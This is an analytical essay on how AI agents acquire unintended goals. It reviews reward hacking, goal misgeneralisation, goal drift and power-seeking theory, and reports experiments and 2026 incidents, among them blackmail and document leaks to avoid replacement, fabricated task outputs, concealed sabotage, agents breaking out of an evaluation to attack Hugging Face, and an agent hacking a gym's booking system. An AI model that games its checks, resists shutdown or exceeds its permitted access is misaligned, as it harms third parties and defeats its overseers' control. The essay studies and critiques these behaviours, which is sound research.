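Designers value an open-ended system because it can produce things they did not foresee, but for the same reason they cannot test all its behaviour in advance. Eiben and colleagues examine this problem in robots that evolve. A computer mixes or randomly alters the designs of successful robots, and 3D printers and robot arms build the offspring. People design only the process that designs the robots, which Eiben and colleagues call "second order engineering".

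These robots need not deliberate about goals, since selection can shape what they pursue. Goals can also emerge by accident in systems whose designers never meant to leave them open. The paper warns that the robots might multiply until they exhaust local resources, as locusts do. They might also become good at their task in ways that harm people, such as dismantling houses for the stone. Or they might become so capable that they arrange people's lives for them, however kindly. Only this last danger requires robots that surpass people in some way, and the intelligence of an animal could be enough for the others.

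Eiben and colleagues suggest allowing reproduction only at a central facility, where people could limit the number of robots, test each new one and shut the process down. They also consider building in values that would make robots avoid reproducing elsewhere. But evolution can alter those values, so people would have to check that each new generation still had them. Robots might also evolve to stop sharing the data that people use to monitor them. As a partial remedy, Eiben and colleagues suggest a compulsory recorder like an aircraft's black box.

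These concerns are based on argument rather than experience. When the paper appeared in 2021, researchers had carried out most robot evolution in computer simulations, and the authors acknowledged that their concerns might seem far-fetched. Their proposal for a central facility would also be hard to apply to software agents. A new robot has to be built somewhere, so people have a chance to inspect it, but an autotelic program could generate hundreds of goals an hour without anyone looking at them. Designers could require a person to approve each goal before the agent practises it, but the agent would then be of little use where people cannot supervise it.

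## Goals that arise without anyone intending them

An agent whose developers chose its goal can still acquire another, either as a step in its task or during training. Training can teach an agent the wrong goal when the score leaves out part of what the developers wanted, and even when the score is sound. An agent can also drift from its assigned goal during a long run. If the hospital agent ordered too many antibiotics, any of these could be the cause, and each would need a different fix.

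### Steps that go beyond the task

*Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues, 2025) gives an everyday example of a goal formed as a step in a task: an agent working on a coding problem decides to download a software library. Agents can also learn such steps in training. When OpenAI trained agents to play hide-and-seek, the hiders learned to build shelters from nearby objects. According to *Rogue AIs*, an overview of the risk posted on the Effective Altruism Forum, they were rewarded only for evading the seekers.

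*AI Deception* (Park, Goldstein and colleagues, 2023) describes an agent that went further than its task required. A user, Neidle, asked AutoGPT to research tax advisers marketing an improper tax avoidance scheme. After doing the research, AutoGPT decided on its own to try to alert HM Revenue and Customs, the United Kingdom's tax authority.

Park and colleagues present this as a real-world case of an AI system pursuing a goal its creators did not intend. But it is an odd example of an instrumental goal, because the alert wasn't needed to complete the research. AutoGPT may have treated the research as a means of stopping the scheme and sent the alert for that larger purpose. Or it may have followed the pattern of written accounts of tax investigations, in which someone often informs the authorities. One anecdote can't show which explanation is right. Running the same request fifty times, with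 and without the word "improper", would give much better evidence.

Goals formed as steps toward another goal are the easiest kind to detect, since they usually appear in the agent's plan or activity log. People can check whether the agent pursues a step only as a means by removing the need for it and seeing whether the agent stops.

### Training on the wrong score

Reward misspecification occurs when developers train a system on something they can measure instead of the result they want. In the best-known example, from 2016, researchers at OpenAI trained an agent to play the boat-racing game CoastRunners. Players aim to finish the course ahead of the other boats, but they also score points by hitting targets along the way. *Rogue AIs* recounts that the agent found a spot where it could hit the same three targets repeatedly. It crashed into other boats, set its own boat on fire and never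 finished the race, but it scored more points than it would have by completing the course.

Anyone watching the boat could see that something had gone wrong, even though its score was high. Detecting this kind of failure requires a check that does not depend on the score. Developers who saw only the hospital agent's stock counts would have no such check.

Developers now train many language models by reinforcement learning, which rewards a system for attempts that work, often on maths and coding problems that a program can mark. Reward hacking, also called "specification gaming", is finding an unintended way to score well. Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner (2026), in *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models*, tested for it in eight settings, five of which involved no coding. In one setting, the model had to complete a series of tasks, but the file describing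 one of them was empty. An automatic check would accept any answer in the right format, and in one run Claude Sonnet 3.7 made up a summary of an article that did not exist. In another setting, an email assistant had to decide whether its user should read a colleague's suggestion to replace the assistant with a better one.

All the frontier models gamed their instructions at least some of the time in most of the settings. To find the source of this tendency, the researchers compared four pairs of openly available models before and after reinforcement learning on reasoning problems. The rate of gaming rose in every pair, by 32 to 170 per cent. On average, it rose by 301 per cent in the coding settings and 43 per cent in the other settings. These are relative increases, so a rise from 10 to 27 per cent of runs would count as 170 per cent. Greater skill may explain part of the increase, because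 some of the earlier models could not get far enough into the harder tasks to game them.

Other tests give very different rates. In *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026), which tested agents that use tools, exploit rates ranged from zero for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 to 13.9 per cent for DeepSeek-R1-Zero. In *EvilGenie* (2025), all three proprietary coding agents hacked their tests at least occasionally, and hacking rates across a wider set of models showed no significant trend over time.

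In *Coding or Cheating?*, Gui (2026) tested whether coding models look for a leaked answer even when none is available. The models attempted 20 difficult tasks from three large software projects, in a sealed environment designed to keep out the published solutions. Nearly every model looked for the answer anyway, mostly on the hardest tasks. Claude Opus 4.8, which served as a baseline, did not, and Gui did not test any GPT models. Gui argues that the models learned this shortcut in training environments where answers did leak. This is plausible, but Gui inferred it from the behaviour of finished models.

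### Learning the wrong goal from the right score

If Gui is right, the models kept a habit that had worked in training even after it stopped working. Goal misgeneralisation is similar, but it can happen even when the score measures exactly what the developers wanted. Langosco and colleagues demonstrated it in 2022. *The Veto Variable* (2026) quotes their description of an agent that "retains its capabilities out-of-distribution yet pursues the wrong goal", where "out-of-distribution" means in conditions unlike those of training.

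Their best-known experiment used a video game called CoinRun. The agents received a reward for collecting a coin and for nothing else, so the goal was correctly specified, as *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) points out. But during training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. *Institutional AI* (2026) reports that when the researchers placed the coin at random, the agents still got past the obstacles skilfully but ignored the coin and headed for the end.

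Training had rewarded both goals equally. Moving the coin in a few levels might not have helped much. If it had been elsewhere in 1 level out of 100, an agent that always ran to the end would still have earned at least 99 per cent of the available reward.

Detecting misgeneralisation requires creating conditions in which the possible goals call for different actions. Training can use the same idea. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) proposes concentrating training on situations where the agent falls furthest short of the best possible score. An agent that ignores coins does badly on levels where the coin is not at the end, so it would train on more of them. This works only if the training environment can produce such levels.

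In a second experiment, agents could collect keys, which were useful only for opening chests. The training levels had twice as many chests as keys, so every key was worth having. When the researchers reversed the proportions, the agents still collected all the keys, although they could use only half of them. Similarly, the hospital agent might keep filling shelves after patients have what they need.

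Evidence from language models is thinner. *Institutional AI* also describes a test of Gopher, an earlier language model that had learned to ask for missing values before working out an expression. It still asked a question when no values were missing. Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) report similar behaviour in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*. They put a useless key in a maze and told a language-model agent to reach a goal square. The agent picked up the key in 17 per cent of runs. Only about 3 per cent of its moves were mistakes, but three quarters of those took it towards the key. They suspect that the agent had learned to associate keys with progress in games, though they did not trace this to anything in its training.

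*Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026), a survey of how language-model agents fail, suggests that training on human feedback may reward answers that look correct, and that over a long task even a small difference between looking correct and being correct could affect many later actions. The survey does not measure how often this happens.

### Losing the goal during a long run

An agent can also start with the right goal and drift away from it as messages, results and its own earlier actions accumulate. Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report: Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents*, put language models in charge of a simulated investment portfolio. They told each model either to maximise profits or to minimise the carbon emissions of the companies it invested in. The models then received news articles and emails that encouraged them to pursue the opposite goal but did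 not order them to switch.

The researchers measured drift by comparing each run with one that had no such pressure:

drift = (share of budget invested in line with the goal, without pressure) − (the same share, with pressure)

An agent that put 80 per cent of its budget into suitable shares without pressure and 60 per cent under pressure would have a drift score of 0.2. When the prompt only stated the goal, agents told to maximise profits scored between 0.51 and 0.93, and agents told to minimise emissions scored between 0.25 and 0.37. Telling agents to ignore everything except the goal removed most of the drift.

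In a harder version, agents were told to pursue profits for a while as a step towards cutting emissions, then switch back. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after 16 rounds of the temporary goal, whereas Claude 3.5 Sonnet switched back almost perfectly even after 64. Agents were generally better at buying the right new shares than at selling the old ones.

To find the cause, Arike and colleagues replaced the history with a single meaningless message of the same length. This produced much less drift, so length alone was not the main problem. When they replaced the agent's earlier replies with random text, drift increased with the number of such replies. This suggests that agents copy the pattern of their own past behaviour, although most of the correlations were not statistically significant.

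Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited Goal Drift*, repeated the test with models released in 2025. These models kept to the profit goal through 30 rounds of pressure with almost no drift. But when they took over from GPT-4o mini after it had drifted, several continued its mistakes. Only GPT-5.1 was consistently resilient across the tests. A hospital that replaced a drifting agent with a better model might therefore keep the problem if it gave the new model the old agent's history.

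Some apparent drift is only confusion about the instructions. GPT-5-mini often failed to follow the goal perfectly until the prompt stated that the budget included shares the fund already held. Drift is also not necessarily bad for people. In a second simulation by Menon and colleagues, set in an emergency department, the assigned goal is to put insured patients first, and an agent "drifts" by giving priority to the sickest. An agent can also stick to its task too rigidly. Tong, Zhao and colleagues (2026) report in *ForesightSafety Bench* that models carrying out tasks tended to disregard commands from humans trying to intervene, which they call "goal fixation".

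The hospital could detect drift by giving a fresh copy of the agent the same stock records and original instructions, then comparing the two agents' orders. Repeating the instructions may reduce drift. In the conversations studied in *Drift No More?* (2025), drift levelled off instead of growing without limit, and reminders of the goal reduced it.

None of these experiments shows an agent acquiring a new final goal, since the goals were all in the prompt. *Rogue AIs* argues that this could happen to systems that keep learning after deployment. People first want money for what it buys and sometimes come to want it for itself, and an AI system might similarly come to value conditions that often accompany success. This argument rests on analogy, and the overview itself calls it speculative.

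### Testing for a goal in behaviour and inside the model

The CoinRun experiment is better evidence of a goal than the AutoGPT case, because the agents kept heading for the same place when the researchers changed the conditions. But behaviour alone can mislead, because an agent may have a goal but lack the skill to reach it. Arghal and colleagues therefore combined tests of behaviour with readings of a model's internal state. They gave GPT-OSS-20B, a language model from OpenAI, text maps of mazes and told it to reach a goal square one step at a time.

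The model made more mistakes in larger mazes and mazes with more walls. Rotating or mirroring a maze, or swapping the start and the goal, made no significant difference. This is evidence against the model having a fixed habit like the CoinRun agents' preference for the right-hand end. When a locked door blocked the way, the model fetched the key in every run.

The researchers trained a probe, a small program that predicts from the model's internal activity what each square of the maze contains. The best probe was right about 70 per cent of the time and located the goal to within two squares on average. They then checked whether the model's moves made sense on the probe's rough map of the maze.

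| Width of maze in squares | Moves that were best in the real maze | Moves that were best on the recovered map | Mistaken moves that were best on the recovered map |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 97.3% | 90.1% | 48.3% |
| 9 | 95.2% | 88.2% | 42.4% |
| 11 | 84.1% | 77.3% | 74.2% |
| 13 | 79.4% | 78.5% | 64.5% |
| 15 | 78.7% | 78.5% | 60.1% |

On average, about 58 per cent of the moves that were mistakes in the real maze were correct on the map recovered from the model's internal state. The model may have been heading for the goal using an inaccurate map. Someone watching only its moves would have counted these mistakes as a failure to pursue the goal. Some of the matches must be luck, since there are only four possible moves and often more than one is correct.

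The model's moves also fitted the real maze better than the recovered map at every size, so the probe was missing information that the model used. The moves fitted the recovered map better when the researchers allowed several possible positions for the model and the goal, but this also makes almost any move easier to justify.

After the model had reasoned about its move, the recovered map's accuracy also fell from 75 to 60 per cent, while another probe's accuracy at predicting the model's next move rose from 41.5 to 66.5 per cent. Arghal and colleagues interpret this as a shift from surveying the maze to choosing an action. They have not shown that the model relies on the information the probes extract. Altering the model's internal activity changed its moves only when they altered all layers at once.

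The experiment is good evidence that a language model can steer towards a goal it has been given, but much weaker evidence about goals nobody gave it, because the goal square was in the prompt. The probes also did not test for keys, so they can't show whether the model treated the useless key as something to pursue or was merely distracted by it.

### The case against talking about goals

Summerfield and colleagues, who work at the UK AI Security Institute, compare research on AI "scheming" with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes language. A chimpanzee named Washoe signed "water bird" on seeing a swan, and many people took this as evidence of real language. The psychologist Herb Terrace later recorded every session with another chimpanzee, Nim, and found that the researchers had been prompting the signs without realising it. Summerfield and colleagues see similar weaknesses in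 work on AI, including reliance on anecdotes, missing control conditions and a readiness to describe machines in human terms.

Their criticism may also apply to most of the behaviour that people attribute to unintended goals. Some of it may be imitation, since language models learn from text full of whistleblowers, cheats and schemers. Some may be role-play. *The Role of Self-Concept In Language Models* (2026) summarises a view that a model can produce many characters, including the helpful assistant. If so, a goal might belong to a character and disappear when the model stops playing it. Some may be error, as when a model fills in a missing summary because it has misjudged what its user would want.

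*Winning at All Cost* (2025) tested models on a game in which they could cheat by editing the game's files. OpenAI's o1 never did so with a blank prompt, but edits made up 63 per cent of its actions with a prompt labelled "creative". It is hard to attribute a goal of winning at any cost to a model that shows no sign of it until the prompt changes.

It is also hard to infer an AI system's goal from its actions. People explain an action by combining a goal with a belief, and they can usually guess an animal's goal, such as food or safety. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) points out that with language models both the goal and the belief are uncertain. A hospital agent that orders too many antibiotics might have the wrong goal, or the right goal and a false belief about demand. On the deflationary view, "goal" is only a convenient description, as when people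 say that water seeks its own level.

Summerfield and colleagues think the evidence is too weak for strong claims either way about whether AI systems have goals, but they accept that agents already form intermediate goals without instruction.

### Why the dispute still matters

Park and colleagues answer the deflationary view by defining deception without requiring an AI system to have beliefs or goals. For reducing risk, they argue, it matters whether the system regularly behaves in ways that would count as deceptive in a person. The same reasoning applies to unintended goals. If AutoGPT had reported an innocent adviser, that adviser could have faced an investigation whether or not the program really had goals.

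This argument is persuasive about harm from behaviour that people have already observed. It is less helpful for predicting what a system will do in new conditions, which is a large part of why people want to know its goals. Before the researchers moved the coin, "it goes for the coin" and "it goes to the end" described the CoinRun agents equally well, so a record of reliable behaviour could not have shown which description would hold after the move.

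Evidence is mixed on how far such tendencies carry over from one setting to another. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) tested models in 21 games with planted loopholes and found that a model's rate of hacking in one setting did not predict its rate in another. This counts against models having a single, stable goal of scoring well by any means. But Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues found that training on reasoning also increased gaming in settings that had little to do with maths or code, so some general tendency seems to spread.

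The hospital's managers could learn more by capping antibiotic orders. If the agent had made a mistake or was copying cautious buyers, it would probably stop at the cap. If its goal was to keep the shelves full, it might split its orders between suppliers or buy a similar drug the cap did not cover.

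## Why different goals can lead to the same harmful means

The managers' cap stops the hospital agent from filling the shelves, which is reason enough for the agent to get round it by splitting its orders. The agent would not have to dislike rules or want power. An agent with a different goal, such as supplying every ward within ten minutes of a request, might get round the cap too, because keeping a large stock nearby would speed up deliveries. Instrumental convergence is the hypothesis that many different final goals would lead capable agents to the same few instrumental goals, such as staying in operation, gaining resources and keeping options open. If the hypothesis is true, an agent with a harmless-looking goal could still come into conflict with people.

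### The basic argument

The idea comes mainly from Omohundro's *The Basic AI Drives* and Bostrom's *The Superintelligent Will*. Omohundro expects a capable agent to protect its final goal, protect itself (perhaps by keeping copies in distant places), improve itself and acquire resources. Bostrom's list is similar and adds developing better technology.

Suppose one version of the hospital agent has the goal of preventing shortages, another of cutting costs and a third of reducing waste. Each can better achieve its goal if it keeps running, controls a larger budget and can choose between more suppliers. But the hospital may need that budget for nurses, and the agent may make it difficult for managers to switch it off. The computer scientist Marvin Minsky imagined an extreme case, in which a machine turns the whole planet into computers to prove a famous mathematical conjecture.

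The argument is strongest for goals that an agent can always pursue further. An agent told to place one order by noon gains little from a bigger budget. Bostrom claims that these instrumental goals raise the chance of success. Sharadin replies in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence* that the argument needs an account of what it means to "promote" a goal. If a second data centre raised the hospital agent's chance of preventing a shortage from 98 to 98.1 per cent, it isn't obvious that the agent would have much reason to acquire one.

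### A theorem about most goals

Some critics think these fears come from projecting human instincts onto machines. *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) examines the question mathematically. It models the world as a finite set of states, with actions that move an agent from one state to another. A goal is a reward function, which gives each state a score. The agent acts optimally, so no other way of acting would score higher. In the main result, only the agent's average score over an unlimited future matters.

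The theorem compares two sets of outcomes in which the agent could remain permanently. If the larger set contains a copy of the smaller one, then most goals make it optimal to end up in the larger set. "Most" here means that if you take any goal and reassign its scores to the states in every possible way, at least as many of the resulting goals will favour the larger set as the smaller one. Models of this kind often represent shutdown as a single state that the agent can never leave, so for most goals it is optimal to avoid shutdown.

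A small case shows why. Suppose shutdown leads to one end state, A, while staying on lets the agent choose between three others, B, C and D. Suppose too that the four scores are independent draws from the same continuous distribution. Ties then have zero probability, and nothing distinguishes one state from another in advance, so each has a 1 in 4 chance of scoring highest. The best state therefore lies on the staying-on side with probability

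P(B, C or D is best) = 1/4 + 1/4 + 1/4 = 3/4.

With n end states on that side, the probability is n/(n + 1), which reaches 99 per cent when n is 99.

Counting rearrangements gives the same answer without probabilities. If a goal scores the four states 10, 6, 3 and 1, there are 24 ways to assign those scores. Shutdown gets the 10 in 6 of them, and one of the other states gets it in the remaining 18.

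Turner and colleagues define power as an agent's ability to achieve a range of goals. They measure it by taking the best score the agent could get for each goal and averaging those scores. If a state's score is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, shutdown scores 0.5 on average, and the best of the three other states scores 0.75. Staying on therefore gives the agent more power in this sense, whether or not it wants power or fears being switched off.

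In the video game Pac-Man, if going left means immediate death and other directions keep thousands of outcomes open, going another way is better for most goals, including goals unrelated to the game's usual score. An AI system that keeps its options open can also benefit people. A related result suggests that a robot crossing a room will tend not to smash a vase straight away, because breaking it would leave the robot with fewer options.

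### What the theorem assumes

Real systems rarely choose optimally in complex environments, and they often cannot observe everything that matters. Turner and colleagues acknowledge both limits but still expect their main conclusions to apply to such systems.

The result also depends on how the options are arranged. Suppose the hospital's managers let the agent choose one of three stock plans for the staff to follow after shutdown, while staying on would commit it to a single fixed plan. By the same arithmetic, shutdown is now the better choice for three goals in four. Even when staying on allows more outcomes than shutdown, the theorem applies only if those outcomes include a close enough match for the ones available through shutdown, and irregular chance events can prevent this match.

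The least realistic assumption is that goals are spread symmetrically, so that every rearrangement of the scores is equally likely, because developers do not choose goals at random. If training made compliance with shutdown the best outcome for 80 per cent of agents and left the others with random goals, only 15 per cent of agents would do best by staying on (0.2 × 3/4).

Turner and colleagues recognise that designers usually try to specify a good reward function and that some rearrangements are more likely than others. They reply that it may still be hard to find a goal that does not reward harmful power-seeking. Training can miss its target, but its mistakes, like those of the CoinRun agents, reflect the training conditions and are not random. To predict how often trained agents would resist shutdown, researchers need to know which mistakes training tends to produce, which the theorem does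 not show.

### Whether power is worth the cost

In *Instrumental Divergence*, the philosopher Gallow distinguishes having something from pursuing it. Being a billionaire might help him reach his goals, but he is unlikely to try to become one, because he values the money less than the time it would take. An agent whose only goal is to fetch a quart of milk as soon as possible would be foolish to hoard resources first, since that would delay the milk.

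The result of the worked case can change if resisting shutdown carries a penalty. Suppose scores again range evenly from 0 to 1, but resisting lowers the agent's score by 0.25, perhaps because it has to give up something it values. Staying on is then the better choice for only about half of all goals, down from three quarters. With a penalty of 0.5, the share falls to about 27 per cent. Turner and colleagues' main result excludes temporary penalties because its agent cares only about the long-run average. An agent that gives more weight to the near future would have to count them.

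One reply is that a superintelligent system would face only minor drawbacks in acquiring resources. Gallow answers that a drawback is something an agent doesn't want, so anyone who assumes the drawbacks are minor is already assuming something about the system's desires.

Gallow also tests the hypothesis on terms that favour it, by imagining a superintelligent agent, Sia, whose desires are selected at random from all possible desires. He asks whether rationality alone would make some of Sia's choices more likely than chance. He finds three such biases: towards leaving less to chance, keeping current desires and having more choices later. He finds none towards survival, self-improvement, new technology or resources as such.

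These results are compatible with the theorem. In Turner and colleagues' models, shutdown usually ends all further choice, so an agent that keeps its options open will also avoid shutdown. In Gallow's broader setting, an agent can keep its options open without avoiding shutdown, as when the hospital's managers offered a choice of stock plans. His argument therefore counts against treating survival and resources as universal aims, but it leaves an incentive to keep options open.

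### How far an agent would go

An agent that seeks power may want only a little of it. Thorstad argues in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) that the case for catastrophe needs a much stronger claim, that a wide range of agents would seek power to a degree that would permanently disempower humanity. He uses himself as an example. He has many uses for money but would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne make a similar point about nation-states, which can seek power without destroying every competitor. However, the threat of retaliation also restrains states, and it might not restrain a much stronger AI system.

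Thorstad accepts that some misalignment is likely but doubts that it will be severe enough to cause catastrophe. A system that valued people drinking green tea slightly too much would be misaligned, but nobody would need to fear it. A catastrophe would require a system that gave far too little weight to human disempowerment, or that valued something else so much that it outweighed everything people would lose.

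He thinks language models' understanding of morality makes such extreme cases less likely. When he asked GPT-4o whether it would give everyone tumours to find a cure for cancer sooner, it refused and gave sensible moral reasons. But the model only had to describe a choice, and it may act differently when it has tools and a task.

Thorstad also thinks it unlikely that a language model would hoard keys as the simple game-playing agents did. But the language-model agent in Arghal and colleagues' mazes did sometimes pick up a useless key. Thorstad is right that such behaviour is far from the misalignment a catastrophe would require, but a catastrophe might not require a wide range of dangerous agents. Joe Carlsmith's argument, which Thorstad criticises, includes a premise about power-seeking that refers only to some misaligned systems.

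### Machines without a survival instinct

A more popular objection is that AI never needed to evolve and so did not develop the survival instinct that leads to an impulse to dominate. LeCun (2019) and the neuroscientist Tony Zador make this argument in *Don't Fear the Terminator*. Boudry (2026), in *Why HAL 9000 Feared Death (and Real AIs Don't)*, similarly contrasts real AI systems with HAL, the film computer that begs an astronaut not to disconnect it.

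Stuart Russell replies that a machine cannot fetch the coffee if it is dead. A system without a survival instinct could still have a reason to avoid shutdown, because shutdown would stop it from finishing its task. LeCun's point is a good answer to anyone who expects machines to inherit human fears, but it does not address Omohundro and Bostrom's argument.

Turner and colleagues did not assume an instinct either, so that objection doesn't affect their theorem. The theorem doesn't apply, however, where choices are not optimal or options are not arranged as it requires. The other objections are that training does not select goals at random, that power has drawbacks, and that an agent may want only a little power. These leave the proof intact but count against using the theorem as a forecast.

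The theorem gives designers a reason to check whether their agents would accept shutdown, but it is weak evidence that any particular agent would resist. Turner and colleagues conjecture that power-seeking agents would accumulate resources at others' expense, but they say that researchers do not yet formally understand when such agents tend to disempower others.

### Blackmail at a fictional company

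Experiments can test whether existing models take harmful steps to protect a goal. The best-known, Anthropic's *Agentic misalignment* (2025), tested 16 models from several developers. Each model handled email for a fictional company. In the main version, the experimenters told the model to serve American interests. The emails then revealed that the company was adopting a global outlook, that an executive planned to replace the model that day, and that the same executive was having an affair.

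Most of the models threatened to expose the affair in at least some runs. In another test, the models faced no threat of replacement, but the company's plans conflicted with their assigned goal. All of them leaked confidential documents in some runs. The models almost never did such things without a threat or a conflict. Claude Opus 4 leaked documents under each of eight different assigned goals, including pairs of opposites, which fits the idea that different goals can lead to the same means. It leaked them least often when its goal was to put ethical principles first.

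Anthropic's researchers acknowledge that the scenarios were contrived. They revised the prompts repeatedly to make harmful behaviour by two Claude models more likely. They removed most honest alternatives, for example by making the rest of the board unreachable, and put the important clues close together, which may have encouraged models to use them. The programmer Willison (2026) quotes a member of Anthropic's alignment team as saying that the point of the blackmail exercise was to have "something to describe to policymakers".

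The experiment therefore cannot show how often agents would do this in ordinary work, and Anthropic had seen no such case in real use when it published the results. The experiment does show that moral understanding is not a reliable safeguard, because some models described blackmail as unethical and then attempted it. Telling Claude Opus 4 not to blackmail anyone reduced the behaviour but did not eliminate it.

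One version of the test fits the theory poorly. The experimenters gave the model no goal and said that its replacement would have the same priorities and perform better. An agent that cared only about those priorities should have welcomed the change, yet most models resorted to blackmail at least occasionally. Anthropic could not tell whether this came from a desire for self-preservation, bad reasoning about the company's interests or suspicion of the emails. Futurism's *Drive to Survive* attributes apparent survival drives in AI models to patterns in their training data. That would explain how a system that never evolved could behave as if it feared death, but the behavior would not then be evidence of instrumental reasoning.

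### Twelve goals and eighteen harms

Anthropic's researchers searched for scenarios that produced bad behaviour, so it is hard to tell which features of those scenarios mattered. Jaipersaud and Creager (2026) varied the features systematically in *Characterizing When Language Models Take Harmful Actions to Protect Their Assigned Goals*. They wrote twelve goals in four families, with three tiers of importance in each family.

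| Family | Low | Intermediate | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model continuity | Avoid ten minutes offline | Avoid a year's removal from use | Avoid permanent replacement |
| Institutional objective | Finish a weekly report on time | Finish a three-month project on time | Stop the organisation abandoning its mission |
| Individual welfare | Spare a user a ten-minute wait | Save a user from losing a month's income | Save a user from a life-threatening injury |
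| Collective welfare | Prevent an hour's outage of a town website | Prevent a regional hospital from closing | Prevent a hundred deaths |

The researchers added two goals from earlier safety tests and paired each of the fourteen goals with each of eighteen harmful actions, which ranged from leaking a meeting schedule to cancelling an emergency dispatch and leaving someone to die. In each of the 252 pairs, the model could protect its goal only by taking the harmful action. They tested one model, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct.

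The researchers first asked the model for a one-word choice and measured how strongly it leaned each way. In separate questions, they asked it to compare goals by importance and harms by severity. A simple sum of the two, in which a more important goal made the model more likely to choose harm and a more severe harm made it less likely, explained more than half of the variation in choices held back for testing. The model therefore seems to have weighed the goal against the harm rather than following a fixed rule of always protecting the goal or always refusing.

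The researchers then turned 94 of the conflicts into fuller stories and simulated mailboxes.

| How the model met the conflict | Runs ending in the harmful action |
|---|---|
| Story in one message, answer in free text | 47.8% |
| Same story, answer by using a software tool | 73.8% |
| Mailbox, with the facts open and the harmful option spelled out | 45.3% |
| Mailbox, with the facts open but the option left for the model to work out | 25.4% |
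| Mailbox, with the facts left for the model to find | 2.8% |

The last version is the most like Anthropic's test, but its low rate of harm is less reassuring than it looks. In 84 per cent of those runs, the model neither took the harmful action nor refused it, often because it hadn't worked out the situation or because it did something else. It refused in about 13 per cent. In the runs where it did one or the other, it took the harmful action about one time in six. A more capable model might find the relevant facts more often, and Jaipersaud and Creager's results can't show what it would do then.

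The higher rates also need careful interpretation, because some of the conflicts are real dilemmas. Many people would leak a meeting schedule to prevent a hundred deaths, so an average over all the conflicts mixes choices that people would condemn with some they might defend.

### From assigned goals to self-set ones

Jaipersaud and Creager assigned every goal in the prompt, and Anthropic did so in most of its tests. A model that does harm to protect such a goal may simply be following an instruction too zealously. Neither experiment shows that a model would form a goal of its own, or would defend a goal learned in training as strongly as one given in its instructions. Jaipersaud and Creager also supplied the conflict and the harmful means, so their tests mainly measure whether a model is willing to use a harmful means that is already available.

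Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) tested newer models in *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*. They note that Anthropic has since reported substantial progress on the original blackmail tests. In some of their simulations, models acted on objections to their work that nobody had assigned them as goals, and in a few of these runs the model committed sabotage and concealed it. But in the clearest case, the scenario's backstory had already described the model as objecting, so the model may have been playing the role it was given. The researchers also caution that they were looking for failures, so the failure rates are a poor guide to ordinary use.

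There is also evidence from outside these scripted scenarios. In July 2026, hundreds of OpenAI agents broke out of a cybersecurity evaluation and attacked systems belonging to the company Hugging Face. Ajeya Cotra, who helped investigate, said in an interview that the agents had worked hard to get better internet infrastructure because it might be generally useful to the group, though they had no specific plan for how it would help them cheat. Their task had not included getting this infrastructure. Their behavior resembles the resource-gathering that Omohundro predicted, although the agents seem to have done this to pass the evaluation and not as a final goal.

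## Harms to people and organisations, in theory and in recorded cases

Until recently, most writing about harm from AI agents was hypothetical. But in 2026, agents broke into or interfered with several outside organisations' systems while working on tasks people had given them. The largest incident was the attack on Hugging Face. Most of the harms researchers had expected are familiar, such as leaked records and costly mistakes, so the first question is what an agent's autonomy adds to them.

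### What autonomy adds

Mitchell and colleagues catalogue a broad range of possible harms. They gathered claims about agents from research, industry surveys, case studies and news articles, and sorted them under 14 values, including safety, privacy, security, accuracy and trust. For each value, they considered how risks and benefits change as an AI model controls more of what a program does.

Inherent risks come from the underlying model and exist at every level of autonomy. Amplified risks grow as people give up control. For some values the effect is mixed, because more autonomy brings both risks and benefits. The table applies part of the catalogue to the hospital agent.

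| Value | Pattern | What could happen at the hospital |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Inherent and amplified | The agent misreads a dose, and every later order repeats the mistake |
| Trust | Inherent and amplified | Pharmacists stop checking orders because the agent is usually right |
| Privacy | Amplified | The agent reads patients' records to forecast demand and passes details to a supplier |
| Security | Amplified | An outsider hides instructions in an email, and the agent follows them |
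| Safety | Amplified | The agent drops a slow supplier and clears out old stock, and together these sensible steps leave a ward without insulin |
| Efficiency | Mixed | The agent saves staff hours of work, then makes a tangle of errors that takes them a week to undo |

Autonomy can increase a risk even if the model gets no worse. Suppose each of the agent's steps is right 99 per cent of the time, its mistakes are independent and a single mistake spoils the result. A 5-step task then succeeds about 95 per cent of the time (0.99⁵), but a 50-step task succeeds only about 61 per cent of the time (0.99⁵⁰). If a pharmacist checked every step and caught nine in ten mistakes, the 50-step task would also succeed about 95 per cent of the time.

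One harm can also lead to another. Mitchell and colleagues point out that people are more likely to trust a system wrongly if it is correct most of the time. Someone who trusts an agent gives it more access, so an attacker who hijacks it can steal more information and use it to find further victims. They also see a particular security problem at the top level of their scale, where an agent that writes and runs its own code could open breaches its developers had not foreseen. At the first four levels, developers control what code an agent can use, so they can, for example, block it from contacting third parties.

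The catalogue shows whether each risk rises or falls, but not by how much. It is based on argument and on other people's claims, including marketing, so it can't show whether a privacy breach at the hospital would be twice as likely if the pharmacist stopped approving orders. That would also depend on what the agent can access, since even an unsupervised agent could not leak patients' records if it had no access to them.

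Almost none of these harms requires an agent to set its own goal. An agent that faithfully pursues the managers' goal can still misread a dose or be deceived by a malicious email. The safety entry comes closest to the concern about self-set goals, because Mitchell and colleagues liken harmless steps that are harmful in combination to instrumental convergence.

Their paper builds on *Harms from Increasingly Agentic Algorithmic Systems* (2023), in which Chan and colleagues urged researchers to anticipate such harms and treated agency as a matter of degree. In their account, a system has more agency if people specify less of how it should reach its goal, if its actions affect the world without a person in between, and if it pursues goals and plans over long periods. Chan and colleagues also insist that calling a system agentic does not shift responsibility for harm away from people.

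### Who answers when nobody chose the act

It can be hard to say which people are responsible when an AI system causes harm. The Turkish news agency Anadolu describes an Australian man who reportedly used an AI agent to get a place in a popular Pilates class. The agent hacked the gym's booking system, booked further ahead than the rules allowed and cancelled another customer's reservation to move the man up the waiting list.

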